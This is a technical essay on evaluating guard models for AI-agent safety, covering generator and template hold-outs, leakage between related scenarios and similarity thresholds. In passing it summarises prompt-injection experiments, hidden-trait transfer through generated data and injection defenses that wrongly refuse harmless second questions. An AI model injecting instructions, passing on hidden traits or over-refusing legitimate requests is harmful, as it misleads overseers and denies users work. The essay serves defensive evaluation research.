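Qwen3-235B-A22B generated the trajectories in ATBench, and three of the four sizes of AgentDoG 1.5 start from smaller Qwen models. This could give them an advantage over guards from other families, but the results show little sign of one. Without guard training, Qwen3-235B-A22B itself classified only 59.2% of the trajectories correctly. Guard training raised accuracy on ATBench by about as much for the Llama-based guard (25.6 points) as for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-based one (26.5 points). This comparison is rough because, before training,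 the Llama model flagged about 94% of all trajectories and the Qwen model about 25%.

The planner has more influence than its position in the table suggests. In the original *AgentDoG* pipeline, the planner first wrote a free-form analysis of how to fit the risk into a task, then a structured plan with the tools, the steps and the exact point where the risk enters. For safe trajectories, the plan also set out how the agent would defend itself. If the planner usually has careful agents ask the user a question just before the dangerous call, a guard could learn that a question at that point means "safe", even when a new dialogue writer phrases it differently.

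Related models can also influence the data through jobs other than writing the dialogue. *SynthSentry* (2026), a method for finding machine-written text in training data, holds out whole model families in its tests. Part of its score depends on how predictable the text is to a panel of other models. Each test also removes the held-out family from this panel, because a related model could reveal which family wrote the text. The same rule makes sense for agent safety data. If developers hold out Qwen as the dialogue writer, no Qwen model should plan, filter or label the training scenarios either.

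### The cross-generator table

To measure how much a guard depends on its generator, developers can train one guard on each generator's scenarios and test every guard on every generator's scenarios. In this invented example with three generators, the numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 80 | 74 |
| B | 88 | 90 | 76 |
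| C | 84 | 78 | 80 |

The diagonal cells, where the same generator wrote the training and test data, average 88%. The other six cells average 80%, so the familiarity gain is 8 points.

This simple subtraction works only because the table is complete. Suppose the score of a guard trained on generator $i$ and tested on generator $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[i=j],$$

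where $r_i$ measures how useful generator $i$'s scenarios are for training, $c_j$ measures how easy generator $j$'s scenarios are to judge, and $\lambda$ is the familiarity gain. Every $r_i$ and every $c_j$ has the same weight in the diagonal average as in the average of the other cells. They cancel in the subtraction, leaving $\lambda$.

A single row can be misleading. Developers who trained a guard only on A's scenarios would see accuracy fall from 94% on those scenarios to an average of 77% on the other generators'. They would report a gap of 17 points, about half of which arises because A's scenarios are easy. Developers who trained only on C's scenarios would find that their guard does slightly better on the other generators' scenarios (81%) than on C's (80%), and might conclude that the generator doesn't matter.

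If developers can fill only one row, they can estimate how easy each column is by testing several untrained models on it. Several are needed because models can differ widely in which test set is harder for them, as they did on the two versions of ATBench.

#### Changing only the generator

The table measures the effect of the generator only if everything else stays the same. Developers can write the scenario skeletons first and divide them into a training group and a test group. Every generator then writes out every skeleton, using the same prompts and tool definitions. For the cell in row A and column B, developers train the guard on A's versions of the training skeletons and test it on B's versions of the test skeletons. Without this division, a guard trained on A's version of the choir scenario could be tested on B's version, which has the same choir, calendar and mistake.

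This design keeps the planner fixed. To vary it too, developers can give each planner the same combinations of risk and tools and have it generate its own plots.

The filter may also reject far more of one generator's scenarios than another's. Developers can keep only the skeletons for which every generator's version passes, though this favors the clearest cases. They can also publish each generator's pass rate. Labels set in the plan can be wrong, because a model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to write an unsafe trajectory or write one in which the agent behaves well. People should therefore check a sample from each generator without knowing which model wrote it.

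With four generators, the table has 16 cells but needs only four trained guards. Each of those guards is trained on a single generator's scenarios, but many developers will want to know how a guard trained on several generators performs on a new one. In the pool of 4,000 scenarios, each generator wrote 1,000, and 200 of those could be set aside for testing. A guard would then train on 2,400 scenarios from three generators and be tested on the fourth generator's 200. The comparison guard would train on 600 scenarios from each of the four, which keeps the amount of training data the same.

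When many models generate the data, holding out one model family at a time is more practical than filling in a full generator-by-generator table. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models from different families to write training data for an agent guard, so a full table would have 5,476 cells. The models wrote different numbers of examples, so an average over all examples would mostly reflect the models that wrote the most.

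### ATBench's transfer experiment

Li and colleagues come close to filling in one row of such a table. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the 2,000 additional trajectories from their engine, then tested it on ATBench and on the external benchmark R-Judge:

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Safe or unsafe | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| ATBench | Risk source, 8 categories | 6.6% | 32.2% |
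| ATBench | Failure mode, 14 categories | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| ATBench | Harm, 10 categories | 8.2% | 31.5% |

The gain was 6.6 points on R-Judge and 25.6 on ATBench's risk sources, but the two tests measure different skills. On R-Judge, the model only decides whether a trajectory is safe, while on ATBench it is given only unsafe trajectories and has to pick the right category. The smaller gain on R-Judge therefore doesn't show that only a quarter of the improvement carries over to a new source.

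The starting points also differ. The model already judged most of R-Judge correctly, so it had little room to improve. Training removed about 35% of its errors there and 27% of its errors on risk sources, so the relative improvement was larger on R-Judge even though the raw gain was smaller. On ATBench, the untrained model did worse than random guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time with eight categories. It may have strongly favored a wrong category or had trouble with the answer format. Part of its improvement probably came from learning how ATBench assigns labels, which doesn't help on R-Judge. For example, ATBench labels the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe as the risk source.

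Li and colleagues argue that the R-Judge result shows the engine captures real safety patterns rather than artifacts of generation. The result is convincing evidence of real patterns, since what the model learned also works on another source. But it doesn't rule out artifacts, because a model can learn useful patterns and shortcuts from the same data. A better test would report safe-or-unsafe accuracy on both benchmarks, before and after training. A much larger gain on ATBench would suggest that the model had also learned features peculiar to the engine.

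Even then, the generator wouldn't be the only difference, because R-Judge also has different tools, shorter trajectories and different labeling rules. The rationales may also matter. AgentDoG 1.5 started from the same base model and reached 92.2% on R-Judge with only about 1,000 examples, but these were carefully selected and included GPT-5.4's reasoning.

### How recognizable and how alike models are

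Language models leave clear traces in what they write. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 11,000 texts from each of a range of models for a given set of prompts. A neural network trained on 10,000 of each model's texts then had to identify the writer of the remaining 1,000:

| Models to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models from different families | Over 90%, with one exception, and up to 99% for many pairs |
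| Two sizes of Qwen2.5 | At most 85.5% |
| All the Qwen2.5 sizes at once | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% |

Different sizes of one model are therefore harder to tell apart than models from different families. The last row shows that training after pretraining can change a model's style a great deal while leaving most of its knowledge the same. These texts were ordinary responses to prompts. A trajectory also contains tool calls in a fixed format, which probably carry weaker traces of the model that wrote them.

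If one model writes the safe scenarios and another writes the unsafe ones, a guard can use writing style as a shortcut to predict the label. When one model writes the whole pool, the guard can only exploit differences in how that model writes safe and unsafe scenarios. *SingGuard-NSFA* largely avoids the shortcut because each of its 74 models writes risky examples and similar harmless ones in pairs.

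#### Similar outputs and shared errors

Models from different developers can be easy to tell apart and still produce much the same content. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example was that metaphors for time from many models fall into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested this example in four ways and found no support for the two groups.

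Schaeffer and colleagues also criticized the comparison behind the general claim. The original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so some similarity was inevitable. A stricter comparison removes much of that similarity, but not all of it, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. In a generator hold-out, a shared prompt can therefore make two generators' scenarios alike even if the models have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the responses more diverse, so adding a second generator isn't the only way to vary a pool.

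Shared errors are a greater concern for models that plan, filter or label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 picked the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

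*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although they have no publicly stated direct relationship. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models that agreed on the correct answer would all be marked wrong. Even so, developers can't assume that two labelers from different companies make independent mistakes.

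#### Related generators and judges

A judge model that is related to the data generator can raise scores directly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this for a student model trained on the generator's data, which the related judge may favor for resembling what it would write. To detect this, developers need a second judge of similar ability that is unrelated to the generator.

They also need a second student, trained on an unrelated generator's data, because one judge may give higher scores overall than the other. Suppose the related judge gives the first student 80 and the second student 70, while the unrelated judge gives them 76 and 72. The first student leads by 10 points with the related judge and by 4 with the unrelated one, which suggests 6 points of leakage.

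In guard training, the labeler has the judge's role. All four sizes of AgentDoG 1.5, including the one with a Llama base, were trained on GPT-5.4's rationales. If GPT-5.4 also labeled the test set, they could score well by repeating its mistakes, even though none of them started from an OpenAI model. Human auditing reduces this problem in ATBench.

Generated data may also pass on traits that no reader could find in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, even though cats never appeared in the data. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B.

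This phenomenon, called subliminal learning, concerns models that share a base, so it matters most to developers who train an agent on data generated by the agent's own base model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, other training methods may avoid the effect. Test scenarios from a new generator wouldn't reveal where an inherited trait came from. Developers would have to train the same base model on another generator's data and compare the two agents' behavior, which means comparing rows in the cross-generator table.

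### Agent safety tests with several generators

Agent safety studies rarely report results by generator, but two come close to a cross-generator test. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has more generators than the other. Its guard, Safiron, judges an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Safiron was trained on about 20,000 plans from AuraGen, a pipeline that writes a harmless plan and then edits a risk into it. Mixtral-8x22B wrote the plans, and Safiron started from Ministral-8B, a smaller model from the same developer, Mistral.

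Eight open models from five developers generated the test set, Pre-Exec Bench. For each scenario, the pipeline drew one model to write a harmless plan, then drew again for a model to add the risk. Three experts had to approve every plan, and reviewers removed near-duplicates. The final benchmark has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans.

Safiron judged 94.9% of them correctly, while the best general model reached 65.2%. Mixtral-8x22B scored only 40.9% because it flagged nearly everything. Safiron learned much more than its generator's own judgment because its labels were based on which plans the pipeline had altered.

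Mixtral-8x22B is also one of the eight test models, so this isn't a clean generator hold-out. If the pipeline drew each model equally often, Mixtral wrote about 12.5% of the harmless plans and had a part in about 23% of the risky ones. The main results average over all eight models. A separate score for the plans Mixtral had no part in would be more informative and require no new training.

Safiron's training and test data also add risks in the same way. In both, the generator model changes one step, replaces several, diverts the plan to a new ending, or inserts a harmful detour before the original last step. These edits may leave similar traces whichever model makes them.

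The standards of Pre-Exec Bench's reviewers also influenced Safiron's training data indirectly, through AuraGen's filter. Huang and colleagues say they kept the benchmark out of all training and model selection for the guardrail, and its plans didn't enter Safiron's training data. But they trained AuraGen's best filter on human reviewers' decisions about which Pre-Exec Bench samples to keep. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training samples, this filter raised Safiron's accuracy from 93.9% to 95.1% and its accuracy on risk categories from 55.6% to 60.2%.

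A smaller test gives better evidence that Safiron can recognize risks from a new writer. Two experts edited harmless AuraGen trajectories by hand to make them harmful, so no language model wrote the risky parts, although AuraGen wrote the rest. The test covered two multi-agent systems, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases for each. With an added component that converts the different formats, Safiron was right more than 90% of the time.

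#### What a random split of Pre-Exec Bench adds

Hong and colleagues later split Pre-Exec Bench for their own guard, in the same way as ASSEBench, so trajectories from the eight generators appear in both the training and test data. Hong and colleagues warn that such trajectories can contain patterns specific to the models that wrote them or added the risks.

The benchmark's mix of models may create one such pattern. If the models were drawn independently and with equal probability, seven in eight risky plans combine text from two models, while each harmless plan comes from one. A guard trained on these plans could learn to look for a change of style in the middle. Safiron couldn't have learned this from AuraGen, which used the same model for both parts of a risky plan. Developers could remove the clue by having a second model rewrite part of every harmless plan too.

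#### Four models running the same agent

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the model that runs the agent, which writes the agent's messages and actions but not the task. They ran the same benchmark tasks with the assistant OpenClaw, powered in turn by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They then tested three guards they had trained on other OpenClaw trajectories. They don't name the model behind those training trajectories, so readers can't tell which of the four results, if any, comes from training and testing on the same model's trajectories.

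The guards' accuracy is hard to compare across the four models because the share of unsafe trajectories differs so much. It is possible to calculate this share from the published results, along with balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on unsafe and on safe trajectories. The last column gives the same measure for four general models without guard training:

| Model running the agent | Unsafe trajectories | Guards' accuracy | Guards' balanced accuracy | General models' balanced accuracy |
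|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 82.4% | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 89.7% | 79.1% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 86% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 70.2% |

By balanced accuracy, the guards did best on Qwen's trajectories, and so did the general models. By plain accuracy, the guards did best on Gemini's, but flagging every one of those would have scored 93%, more than the trained guards did. The guards' lead over the general models was between 11 and 17 points in every row. The lead was smallest on Gemini's trajectories, but only 19 of those were safe, so a few verdicts could change it considerably. There is no clear sign that these guards depend on one model's style.

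Their scores varied much more on other benchmarks. One of the three guards scored 86.4% on the earlier, 500-case ATBench, 67.4% on ASSE-Safety and 57.8% on R-Judge, where an untrained Llama model that flagged every unsafe case scored 53.7%. The four OpenClaw test sets share their tasks, tools and log format, which seem to affect this guard's performance more than which model runs the agent.

### What counts as a different generator

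A new model name isn't enough to make a generator different, and neither is a recognizable style. Instruction training made Qwen2.5-7B easy to tell apart from its own base version, but both learned from the same pretraining data and may have many of the same blind spots. For a hold-out, the degree of relationship matters more:

| Test generator | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Another size or version of the training generator | The guard doesn't depend on one exact model |
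| A model trained on the training generator's outputs | Little more than this, even if another company made it |
| A model from an unrelated developer | The guard doesn't depend on one family's style |
| People and working software | The guard can handle text that no language model wrote |

Developers should group a model family with any models trained on its outputs, and hold out the whole group. To claim that a guard works with new generators, they should at least test it on data from an unrelated developer's model. Testing the Qwen-based guards on ATBench wouldn't meet this standard if the guards' training data also came from a Qwen model, even an older or smaller one.

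Relationships between models aren't always public, as the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models suggest. Before generating a pool, developers can check candidate models by having each one judge the same human-labeled trajectories. Two models that make mostly the same mistakes are a poor choice for opposite sides of the split, even if they have different names. The check works best on difficult trajectories, because easy ones produce few mistakes to compare.

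## Holding out prompt templates and keeping related scenarios together

If developers give an unrelated generator the old prompt templates, the new scenarios would still follow the same outline, with the deadline in the same sentence and the risk at the same step. Reserving some templates for the test split avoids this. Developers also need a rule for scenarios that share some other origin, because these can be even more alike.

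### Scenarios with a common origin

Call two scenarios siblings if they come from the same template, seed or skeleton.

- **Template:** the choir secretary and the dentist's receptionist fill the same slots in the same text.
- **Seed:** a model rewrites one existing example several times. The pipeline in *UniGuard* (2026), for instance, turns each source example into longer conversations, agent traces and traces with several agents.
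- **Skeleton:** a planner's outline becomes a safe and an unsafe version, as in ATBench. In the ATBench cases with a delayed trigger, Li and colleagues give both versions the same earlier context, and they diverge only at the step where the agent either acts on the risk or deals with it.

Siblings also appear when developers run one scenario many times. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a response is harmful, includes answers from 16 models to every question, so one question can appear 16 times or more. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) reports 14,700 scored records from 350 scenarios, each tested with seven models, three prompts and two settings of a safety gate. The paper notes that the extra prompts and replays don't create independent scenarios.

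### How often a random split separates siblings

Suppose $m$ scenarios share a template and developers send a share $q$ of the pool to the test set at random. A test scenario has no sibling in training only if the other $m-1$ scenarios all went to the test set too. In a large pool, the chance that it has at least one sibling in training is therefore about

$$1 - q^{\,m-1}.$$

With a 20% test set, this gives:

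| Scenarios per template | Test scenarios with a sibling in training | Average number of siblings in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 99.84% | 3.2 |
| 20 | All but about 1 in 19 trillion | 15.2 |

A larger test set hardly helps, because with 20 scenarios per template, developers would have to put more than 96% of the pool in the test set for even half of the test scenarios to have no sibling in training.

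*AgentDrift* has about 50 trajectories for each of its 250 task templates. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that every template appears in the training, validation and test parts of their random split.

### What a guard can learn from a split pair

A guard that has seen a sibling in training may recognize the story and repeat the sibling's label. Let $c$ be its accuracy when it judges a scenario on its merits, $r$ the share of test scenarios where it copies instead, and $p$ the chance that the sibling has the same label. Its score is then

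$$s = (1-r)\,c + r\,p.$$

If the guard is 80% accurate when it judges a scenario itself and copies a sibling's label a quarter of the time, it scores 85% when siblings always share a label and 60% when they always have opposite labels. Copying raises the score if $p$, the probability that siblings share a label, is greater than $c$, the guard's accuracy without copying, and lowers it if $p$ is less than $c$.

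Related scenarios have opposite labels when one skeleton is used for both safe and unsafe versions. If the training set contains the choir scenario in which the agent deletes all four rehearsals, a guard that has memorized that story will also flag the safe version, in which the agent asks first. A random split can therefore make a guard look worse than it is, as well as better. If a template has 20 scenarios, half of them safe, each scenario has 9 siblings with the same label and 10 with the opposite one, so a guard that copies the label of a random sibling will be right slightly less than half the time.

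*AgentDrift* shows both effects. The lookup table based on invented users was right 93% to 98% of the time in the four domains where the user usually predicts the label. In email, where the user doesn't, the table was right 47.7% of the time, while always answering "no attack" would be right about 54% of the time.

The remedy is to keep the safe and unsafe versions of a scenario on the same side of the split. If both are in the training set, the guard learns to look for what differs between them, since the story they share no longer predicts the label. If both are in the test set, developers can score by pair, counting a pair as correct only if the guard judges both versions correctly. A guard that misses the difference gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets 50% of the scenarios right but none of the pairs.

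Keeping pairs together doesn't remove shortcuts created by how the pairs are written. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed 80 recorded web tasks through a vision-language model, with and without an injected instruction, and trained probes to detect the injection. They split the data by recording, so both versions of a step were always on the same side of the split. When the injection was in page text or tool output, the probes reached AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used only four numbers, one of them the difference in length from the clean version, reached 1.000, because every injection added text.

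A deployed guard has no clean version to compare lengths with, so this classifier would be useless in practice. But its perfect score shows that the way the pairs are built can reveal the label. A probe for injected banners on the screen reached 0.998, yet the study found no clear evidence that it could tell a malicious banner from an otherwise identical one filled with gibberish. That comparison had only 20 test recordings, which may have been too few to detect such an ability. Developers can reduce the problem by adding harmless text of similar length and style to the safe version of each pair.

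### Building the groups

The grouping procedure treats the pool as a network in which each scenario is a point and each sign of a common origin is a link:

1. Record the template, seed, skeleton and source prompt of every scenario.
2. Link any two scenarios that share one of these.
3. Link near-duplicates, meaning scenarios whose text or meaning is more similar than a chosen threshold.
4. Find the connected components. Two scenarios belong to the same component if a chain of links joins them, even if they aren't linked directly.
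5. Assign whole components to training or test. It helps to place the largest first, each on the side that is furthest below its target size, while keeping labels and risk subcategories in balance.
6. Find the closest training scenario for every test scenario, and have people read the closest matches.

For example, the choir scenario may share a template with the receptionist scenario, which shares a skeleton with a scenario about a vet. All three go on the same side of the split, even though the choir and vet scenarios are not directly linked.

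*Beyond Plausible Prediction* states the resulting condition compactly. If $\gamma_i$ is the group of scenario $i$, then

$$\gamma_i = \gamma_j \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{split}(i) = \mathrm{split}(j).$$

Its developers form the groups before splitting the data and check afterwards for exact and semantic overlap. The same rule should apply to validation data, since tuning a threshold on scenarios related to those in the test set can also raise the score. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors agree with students' mistakes, keeps all variants of a "trap" together when it separates the cases used to refine the scoring rules from those used for the final results.

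Recorded origins are a more reliable way to group related scenarios than names or exact text. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) sorts 698 scenarios into 298 groups by name, ignoring the number at the end of each name. It builds one test from 81 groups represented in the source pool and another from 62 new groups, which is useful for comparing familiar and unfamiliar groups. But it warns that scenarios with different names may still have similar content.

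*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, groups examples by a hash, a short code computed from the prompt, so that cheating and honest answers to the same prompt stay together. But changing a single character produces a different hash, so a lightly edited prompt would count as unrelated.

### Finding near-duplicates

A simple measure of text overlap divides the number of word sequences that two scenarios share by the number that occur in either. If each contains 400 different five-word sequences and 300 occur in both, the overlap is 300/500, or 0.6. This works well for filled templates, where most of the text stays the same.

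Comparing exact text works poorly for paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which checks public attack collections for contamination, explains that two collections can share little exact text and still contain paraphrases of the same template. It therefore also compares embeddings and records each held-out prompt's similarity to its closest training prompt.

Checking that examples are unique is even weaker. In *AgentDrift*, 99.7% of the tool outputs with an injected instruction are unique, but 28.9% contain an address at the same invented domain and a quarter share one four-word phrase. About three-quarters of the harmless trajectories written to look suspicious mention the same amount of money. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace this repetition to the single worked example in each prompt and to the generator's tendency to reuse a pattern. They recommend masking domains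 and amounts at test time so that a detector can't rely on them.

How much overlap developers find between training and test data also depends on which part of a scenario they compare. *EMBGuard* (2026), a guard for robots and other embodied agents, uses two test sets. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only 10.2% and 9.0% of their scenarios have a hazard pattern close to one in the training data, but more than 80% of the objects involved in the test hazards also appear there.

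Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across the datasets used in the leave-one-dataset-out study, all of them benign prompts such as common instructions and email headers. Average text similarity was 0.635 between prompts in the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts in different datasets.

Leaving out a dataset doesn't eliminate all the leakage from this overlap, although Fomin writes that it does. If two datasets contain the same email header and developers leave out only one of them, the other copy stays in training. This can make the held-out score too high on benign prompts, which supports Fomin's other conclusion that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between the random split and the hold-out. The duplicates can't explain how well the probes detected attacks they hadn't trained on, because none of the duplicates were attacks.

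Developers should link near-duplicates in paired data rather than automatically delete them. The safe and unsafe versions of a skeleton can be almost identical, so a deduplication tool that keeps only one would delete half of the pair.

### Choosing the similarity threshold

If the similarity threshold is too high, paraphrases end up on both sides of the split. If it is too low, chains of weak links join scenarios that have little in common, until one component contains most of the pool and little is left to split.

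This can happen suddenly. Suppose the pool of 4,000 scenarios has 200 templates with 20 scenarios each, and the similarity check also creates some false links between templates at random. Nearly 8 million pairs of scenarios come from different templates, but a giant component starts to form when templates average one link each, which takes only about 100 false links. With 200 false links, it would contain about 80% of the pool. In practice, false links cluster more than random ones, so the numbers would differ, but a tiny error rate can still ruin the split.

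Grouping trajectories by their recorded origins can cause the same problem. The email domain of *AgentDrift* has 2,600 trajectories that combine 50 tasks with 47 invented users. Linking trajectories that share either a task or a user would almost certainly join the whole domain into one group. Developers could instead link trajectories only by task and replace names and addresses with placeholders. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend such placeholders, as long as they still show who is a contact and which addresses are outside the organization.

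For a generated pool, developers have several ways to break up a giant component:

- Remove shared system prompts, tool definitions and stock phrases before measuring similarity.
- Raise the threshold for similarity links, but keep every link based on a shared template or skeleton.
- Delete the few scenarios that connect otherwise separate clusters.
- Use only recorded origins to form the groups, then delete any training scenario that is too similar to a test scenario. This prevents chains, but it costs training data.

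If the giant component is still there after these steps, the pool probably has too little variety for a template hold-out, and the developers need new templates. Putting that component in training and testing on the rest would satisfy the rule, but the test would consist of the pool's oddest scenarios.

No single threshold suits every pool, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the length of the text. The 0.9 cutoff in the TS-Bench overlap check, for example, may be too strict or too lenient elsewhere. Developers can calibrate the threshold by comparing similarity scores between known siblings with those between scenarios that share no template, subcategory or tool suite. They should then read some pairs near the cutoff and report the test score at two or three thresholds.

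Biologists have the same difficulty with related molecules. *Refnd* (2026) compares ways to split data on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, so that no test peptide is more than 50% identical to one in training. A random split left many test peptides far above that limit, including some exact or nearly exact copies. MMseqs2, a standard clustering tool, left a substantial share above it. Refnd's method left only a few, and the paper attributes these remaining cases to the method's approximate search for neighbors. A pool of 4,000 scenarios has only about 8 million pairs, so developers can compare every pair exactly.

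### Do models learn the wording?

Some classifiers rely on wording to a remarkable degree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the activations of language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. The correct answer for these new requests was "benign". Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent requests to change their sentence patterns as well. The results for requests from AdvBench were:

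| Model | Harmful originals | Innocent, same sentence pattern | Innocent, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers flagged about three-quarters or more of the innocent requests that kept the harmful pattern, and far fewer after paraphrasing. Across four sources of harmful requests, accuracy on innocent requests with that pattern ranged from 8% to 37%. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the activation classifiers on the ordinary test, mostly scoring above 95%, so that test evidently didn't require much understanding of harm.

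The harmful and ordinary training requests came from different datasets, so the effect would probably be weaker in a pool of paired scenarios. The paraphrases may also have been easier because GPT-4o made them sound more like ordinary requests. Even so, *False Sense of Security* gives strong evidence that a model can learn the form of a safety case and make little use of its content.

Models trained to resist prompt injection can have a similar weakness. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless prompts, varying one feature at a time. In one test, each prompt contained two exam questions. Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused 0.5% and 4%. In many training examples, the attack comes after the user's task, so the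 model seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes last. Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%.

The size of the position effect varied. On a small set of harder mathematics problems, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 13.3% of second questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. These defenses are meant to make a model somewhat less likely to follow late instructions, since a simple injection often looks like an extra task at the end, but a user who asks two legitimate questions would find the resulting model unusable.

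If every template puts the attack last, a guard can rely on the attack's position and still do well on templates it has never seen. Held-out templates should therefore differ from the training templates in structure as well as vocabulary. For example, the risk could come early, or a harmless request could come late.

*ToolHazard* (2026) tested held-out wording directly and got a more encouraging result. It generates simulated environments with injected instructions, each presented in one of six ways. The researchers trained an agent on three of these and tested it on the other three. The share of successful attacks fell from 37.19% to 26.92%, close to the result of training on all six, so most of what the agent learned seems to carry over to new wording. Training on the test wording helped little more, which means the remaining attacks mostly succeeded for reasons other than unfamiliar wording.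 The experiment tried only one split of the six attack types, and the same pipeline planned the attacks for both training and testing.

Varying the format during training may also help a little. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order and identifiers of the policies their guard can choose from, and add irrelevant ones, so that it can't learn to pick a policy by its position. Without these variations, the guard's F1 score fell on all six benchmarks, and the average dropped from 88.15 to 87.47.

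### What new wording leaves unchanged

Like any group hold-out, a template hold-out changes only one property. The secretary's agent might receive its request as a forwarded note instead of a direct message, but the danger is still a delete call in a shared calendar, described in the generator's usual phrases. A good score is therefore weak evidence of performance on a new risk or a new tool.

Even when templates are held out, the content that fills their slots can be familiar. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests detectors for attempts to extract confidential text from a model, and each test case combines an attack template with a piece of protected content. It has separate tests for new content with familiar templates, familiar content with new templates, and new content with new templates. If only the templates were held out, the detector would be tested on protected text it had already seen.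 The task hold-out in *AgentDrift* has this problem because it keeps the same invented users.

A template hold-out can also make the test set less representative. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading printed forms, has 7,000 examples from 70 templates, and its test set contains 1,100 examples from 11 of them. Moving one template in or out changes a subject area's share of the test set by about 9 percentage points. The training forms have one to eight regions, but the test forms have only four to six, so the test can't measure performance on the simplest or most complex forms. Developers of agent safety data can check for such gaps before training by comparing the training and test sets on trajectory length, number of tool calls and the step at which the risk appears.

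## Combining hold-outs and calculating the uncertainty

A hold-out on one property can be almost as easy as a random split if the model gets most of its advantage from another property. The clearest measurement of this comes from biochemistry. Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. Either the enzyme or the molecule can be familiar from training, much as a scenario can have a familiar risk or a familiar tool suite. One of the models, FusionESP, had these AUCs:

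| What is new in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Enzymes, at most 80% identical to any in training (the field's usual split) | 0.955 |
| The same, with a smaller dataset | 0.944 |
| Whole clusters of similar enzymes | 0.912 |
| Individual molecules | 0.724 |
| Whole clusters of similar molecules | 0.550 |
| Clusters of both | 0.543 |

FusionESP does little better than guessing when the molecules are new, but researchers who held out only enzymes would conclude that it performs well on new cases. Holding out individual molecules hid part of the problem, because similar molecules stayed in the training data. When whole clusters of molecules were held out, also holding out enzymes made almost no difference.

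In an agent safety pool, the risk, the tools, the generator or the template could matter most. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on such a pool, so developers can't tell in advance which single hold-out would be enough.

### Holding out several properties at once

To test on scenarios that differ from the training data in several properties at once, developers choose held-out groups for each property. They test only on scenarios that belong to a held-out group for every property, train only on scenarios that belong to no held-out group, and discard the rest.

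The pool of 4,000 scenarios has 5 for every combination of 20 subcategories, 4 generators and 10 tool suites. Suppose developers hold out 5 subcategories, 1 generator and 3 suites:

- Test: 5 × 1 × 3 × 5 = 75 scenarios.
- Training: 15 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 1,575 scenarios.
- Discarded: 4,000 − 75 − 1,575 = 2,350 scenarios.

Each discarded scenario mixes held-out groups with groups used in training, such as a scenario about a held-out risk category written by a training generator. Adding these scenarios to the training set would expose the model to held-out groups, while the test set would no longer be limited to unfamiliar groups if it included them.

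In a balanced pool, if $h_k$ is the share of groups held out on property $k$, the test set contains a fraction $\prod_k h_k$ of the pool and the training set contains $\prod_k (1-h_k)$. Holding out groups on another property shrinks both sets. If every combination also came in the same set of templates and developers held out a fifth of the templates, only 15 test scenarios and 1,260 training scenarios would remain.

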